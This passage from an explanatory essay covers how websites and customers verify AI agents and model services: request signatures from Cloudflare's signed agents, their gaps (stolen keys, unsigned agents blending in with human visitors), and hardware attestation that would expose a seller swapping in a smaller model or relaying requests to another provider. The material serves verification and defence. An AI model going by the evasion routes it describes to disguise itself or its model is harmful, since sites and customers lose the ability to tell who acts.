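A valid signature proves that the sender could use the private key. It doesn't identify the model, since the operator can switch models without changing keys. It also can't reveal that a key was stolen, because the thief produces the same signatures as the owner. The operator can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but until then the thief's requests look genuine.

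The signature also doesn't identify the person behind the task. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a category called "signed agents". Lee explains in *The age of agents* that an end user generally directs such an agent, while the agent's infrastructure or browser platform signs the requests. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. The operator may know which customer was using the agent, but the website doesn't learn this from the signature.

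Browserbase's inclusion is relevant to the dispute with Perplexity. If the hidden crawler's requests had carried Browserbase's signature, Cloudflare would have known at once whose browsers they came from, but not which customer had rented them. A platform can solve this by giving customers their own keys. Cloudflare does something similar for its URL Scanner, which runs on its browser service but has a separate signature.

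Goose raises another difficulty because it is an open-source tool designed to run on the user's own computer. The user can copy a private key stored there into another program. An operator can instead keep the key on its own server and control which requests it signs, but it then has to make sure that those requests come from Goose.

For the forty orders, a missing signature could be more useful than a valid one. If A signs every request and the orders arrived unsigned, A almost certainly didn't place them, however closely the clicks and pauses match. The shop would first have to rule out a technical fault and any intermediary that removes headers. The inference works only for an agent that always signs.

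If the orders did carry A's valid signature, imitation would be unlikely unless someone had stolen the key. But a thief who used A itself would also get valid signatures, and the shop would have to ask A's operator which accounts placed the orders. Behavioral evidence would still help reveal a sudden change in how an account or key was being used.

### Few agents sign

Staufer and colleagues found only one agent in their index that signed its requests at the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent. More products may sign by now, and Wang and colleagues note that bot-detection companies have begun to support Web Bot Auth. They add that the system is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave their agents unsigned, and even honest operators may not sign consistently.

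An honest operator gains most from signing when sites treat signed agents better. Cloudflare plans to let its larger customers write security rules for signed agents as a group. But a shop that blocked every unsigned agent would have lost nearly all the agent products in the index, along with the people who use them. It would also need another way to detect unsigned agents that blend in with human visitors. For now, a shop has to accept some unsigned visitors and judge them by their behavior.

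### Hardware attestation for model services

A customer who pays for model T wants to know which model produced the answer, but a signature from the seller would show only who sent it. Hardware attestation could show which model was used. It requires processors that can run software in a protected area, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the original changes. That software can then check the hash of the model's weights. The processor signs a report with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published values for T. The report also includes a public key for the connection, so the customer knows the answers come from the protected software and not from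 another machine.

A seller that loaded a smaller model would produce the wrong hash, even if GhostPrint had trained that model to pass every behavioral test. Software that secretly forwarded requests to Claude would have a different hash too. Attestation could therefore have exposed the relaying Anthropic describes, but only if customers had demanded it and someone had inspected the approved software.

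That inspection is one of the main burdens. A hash doesn't show what the software does, so either the seller has to publish its code or an auditor has to examine it in private. Someone also has to confirm that the hashed weights are T's. The company can keep closed weights secret during these checks, but customers then have to trust the auditor. Every software update changes the hash, and large services update often.

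The seller also needs suitable hardware throughout the service. A large model runs on many graphics chips at once, and the system has to protect the data that moves between them. Encrypting this data slows the service by an amount that depends on the model and the equipment. Customers must also trust the chip manufacturer. A dishonest seller has the machine in its own building, where it can try physical attacks that a remote intruder couldn't.

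Attestation would help the shop only if A's operator sent the report with each request. The shop would then know which model had chosen the products, but not whose instructions it was following. A fraudster running a private agent would leave the report out.
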